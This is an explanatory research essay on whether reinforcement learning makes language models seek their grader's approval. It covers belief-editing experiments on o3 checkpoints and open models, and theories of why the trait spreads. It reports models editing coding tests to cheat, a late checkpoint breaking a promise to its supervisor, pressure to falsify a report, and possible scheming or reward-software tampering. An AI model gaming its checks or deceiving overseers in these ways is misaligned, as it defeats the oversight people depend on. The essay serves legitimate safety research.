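The researchers began by teaching models the preference of a single authority, but this failed on models whose goals they already knew. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about an EU law requiring list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python). It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that cares about users could similarly assume that users like whatever the grader rewards.

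The final design prevents this inference by putting two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer explicit loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks. If the first copy uses comprehensions in a share $p_1$ of its answers and the second in a share $p_2$, the measure is the difference between their log-odds:

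$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To see what the subtraction removes, suppose that the model starts with log-odds $b$ of using comprehensions, and that the beliefs about the two authorities shift this by $g$ and $d$. The first copy then has log-odds $b+g-d$ and the second has $b-g+d$, so

$$\Delta=2(g-d).$$

The measure cancels out the model's original taste in code. It also cancels out any tendency to copy a style just because documents praise it, provided that the documents about the two authorities are equally persuasive. The measure gives only the difference between two pulls, so it can't determine how strong either one is.

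The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least to a model writing code. Each corpus contained about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens (pieces of text), with lengths matched across authorities to within about 500 tokens. The documents described what the authorities preferred but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences. Besides comprehensions against loops, the researchers tested single against double quotation marks, and code that recovers from errors against code that stops at once. These choices are matters of taste, so a model has little other reason to change them.

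Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One was trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority the model was trained to please. For instance, when the grader and users had conflicting preferences about comprehensions, swapping those preferences changed the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The results for the user-pleasing model were less clear, and it leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of task. The researchers attribute this mainly to its training, because the unmodified model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its goal least well.

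### One training run of o3

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving its abilities, without safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

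On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The grader's increase was clear on short Python tasks and on one agentic task, where the model uses tools to work through a problem. The evidence was mixed on two other kinds of task.

The agentic task also tested the model on something with higher stakes than quotation marks. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish the job, but to get the necessary permissions it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set taught the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

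| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the model's beliefs about which authority wanted what roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty made little difference while the grader seemed to want the task finished, but learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to such changes than the early one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report.

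The most direct evidence that rewarding success can strengthen this sensitivity comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded for passing coding tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its unmodified version on short Python tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader's preference on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them can't explain why the models became more responsive to the grader's taste in code.

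These comparisons use only one fine-tuned copy per setting. The researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe, and the final rates ranged only from 82 to 86 per cent. But any two of the five corpora shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so fully independent repetitions might vary more.

### What else could explain the results?

The documents might have taught the behaviour directly. For coding style, the swapped design makes this unlikely, because both copies read equal amounts of praise for each style and still behaved differently. The worry is more serious for honesty, because those documents were close to the promise task. They described tasks blocked by a constraint, and whether an agent earns reward by secretly breaking the constraint or by admitting failure. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original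 rate, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of text about honesty. But a general push towards honesty would affect both copies, so it can't by itself explain why they differed so much at the late checkpoint.

Later checkpoints might also learn more from documents, or recall them more often because they reason for longer. The flat gaps between the other authorities seem to count against this but don't rule it out. Suppose the grader has a pull of 1, and users and the leadership each have a pull of 0.5. If better learning doubles all three, the gap between the grader and users grows from 0.5 to 1, while the gap between users and the leadership stays at zero. Højmark and colleagues examined better learning, longer reasoning and several other explanations separately, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

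The effect of memory is harder to separate from the effect of motive. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but didn't mention the leadership's preference for double ones. If a model remembers facts about graders more readily than facts about anyone else, it will follow graders' preferences more often, even without a stronger desire to please them. But a model pursuing a grader's approval would have reason to look for facts about what the grader likes.

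The model may instead be playing a character. It has read plenty about AI systems in training, and a prompt that resembles a coding exercise may lead it to act like one that tries to please its grader. The belief test can't rule this out, because such a character would also change its behaviour when it learned something new about the grader. The three models used to check the method also began with role-play. The researchers told gpt-oss-120b to act for a particular authority, kept the runs where it did, and had it rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own aim. They concede that this probably taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences. For the pointer view, whether the network's concept of a grader affects its actions matters more than whether we attribute the goal to the model or to a character, and the test provides evidence about that effect.

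Some evidence also comes from editing a model's activations directly. Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic edited the activations of its model Claude Fable 5 to weaken the representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These tests support the causal claim without relying on documents, because they changed the representation itself.

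The model may also have several motives. Because the gap is relative, a model could favor the grader over users but give more weight to something nobody tested, such as the written rules OpenAI gives its models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that do well in training, and expects real systems to have blurred mixtures of them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems' score-chasing as still somewhat incoherent. That is more consistent with many habits that draw on the concept of a grader than with a single goal slot.

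The test also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer. Both would respond to news about the grader for as long as the grader had power over them, just as Hubinger's Luther and Pascal both follow each new reading of the Bible. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes current models as more like the first kind, with no ulterior motive, but predicts a continuous range between the two.

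### When the edit has no effect

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect didn't appear, and this negative result is harder to interpret than the o3 finding. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, in which case the o3 finding doesn't apply to every model trained in this general way. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

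A model can answer questions about a new belief correctly and still fail to use it in a task. Højmark and colleagues had this problem early on. They made the new beliefs easier to recall by removing a tag that earlier researchers had placed before each document and by leaving ordinary text out of the training data, but recall remained low on some tasks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a related failure, in which training on documents didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to hack its reward also makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The documents, about 56,000 of them given to Llama 3.3 70B, presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. Similar explanations in a prompt can partly prevent the problem, so a belief learned from documents may have less influence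 than a prompt on what a model learns from later training. In the grader test, a shallow belief would tend to hide a goal pointer, and would not easily produce a large gap in a model without one.

The method may also stop working as models improve, because a model that noticed a planted belief could hide how it would normally respond. Højmark and colleagues searched their results for signs that models doubted the planted beliefs and found no clear cases.

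### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 results suggest that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but not why. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, named after George Price, to track how traits spread among a model's outputs. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

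where $z$ is 1 if an output shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the factor by which training changes the frequency of that output. If 10 per cent of outputs show a trait, and training reinforces them by 20 per cent while leaving the others alone, the trait's share rises to 11.8 per cent. A trait that never appears can't spread, however useful it would be.

The equation applies to any trait that correlates with reward, even if the trait doesn't cause the reward. A model might mention graders more often as training goes on because it tends to mention them on problems it would solve anyway. A rise in reward-seeking therefore doesn't show that reward-seeking was improving the score.

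Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that one such pressure is the variety of reinforcement learning, with more variety making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts out a thousand times as likely to use a habit suited to one environment as to reason about its grader. Both work equally well, and each of 20 rounds of training doubles the odds of any successful strategy relative to unsuccessful ones. In a single environment, both strategies double 20 times, so the habit remains a thousand times as likely. If the rounds are divided among $N$ environments that each need a different habit, a given habit doubles only $20/N$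 times. Reasoning about the grader still doubles 20 times, which makes it

$$\frac{2^{20-20/N}}{1000}$$

times as likely as the habit. With two environments, the two strategies end up about equally likely. With four, reasoning about the grader is 33 times as likely, and with 20 it is 524 times as likely.

*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare at first. The variety needed follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

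The argument assumes that what a model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the rest. The argument also applies to any other strategy that works everywhere, such as reading instructions carefully or checking one's work. Training on varied environments would favour reward-seeking over those strategies only if guessing what the grader will score highly earns more reward than doing the task well, for instance because the grader has exploitable flaws. The o3 study doesn't test whether variety has this effect, because it compared stages of one run. A direct test would train copies of one model for equally long on different numbers of environments and then edit their beliefs about the grader.

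### The grader's wishes and the reward signal

Nobody rewarded the edited copies of o3 for following their new beliefs. They changed their behaviour because of documents about a grader, some of whose supposed preferences the researchers had made up. They were responding to a latent variable in their world model, so the goal behind their reward-seeking is closer to $U(Z)$ than to the sum of rewards, which was the first of the three objectives a designer could give a cleaning robot.

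Meinke sometimes prefers the name "grader-sycophancy" because the model may not be thinking about its training reward, only about pleasing some imagined form of oversight. Its concept of oversight may be quite loose. OpenAI notes, in a post about models that reason about oversight outside the scenario in front of them, that these models may use "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably. The belief test shows that documents about a coding grader affect this concept, but a version of the disjunction problem remains, because the concept might cover graders, monitors and anyone else who checks the model's work.

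The test also can't distinguish the goal of earning the grader's approval from the goal of maximizing the number that the training system records. In the documents, the grader gives higher scores to the code it prefers, so both goals lead to the same style. New documents could distinguish them by describing a grader that prefers double quotation marks, but whose results pass through faulty software that always records full marks for single ones. A model with the first goal would then use double quotation marks, and a model with the second would use single ones. If the model also had access to the software, only the second goal would give it a reason to tamper with it.

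A goal about a grader is harder to interpret once the model is deployed and nothing is scoring it. If the model knows this, "what my grader wants" may refer to nothing, just as "the happiness of ghosts" does, and the model's behaviour would depend on its other motives. If it imagines a grader anyway, it could keep behaving as it did in training, but its behaviour would then depend on what it imagines the grader wants.
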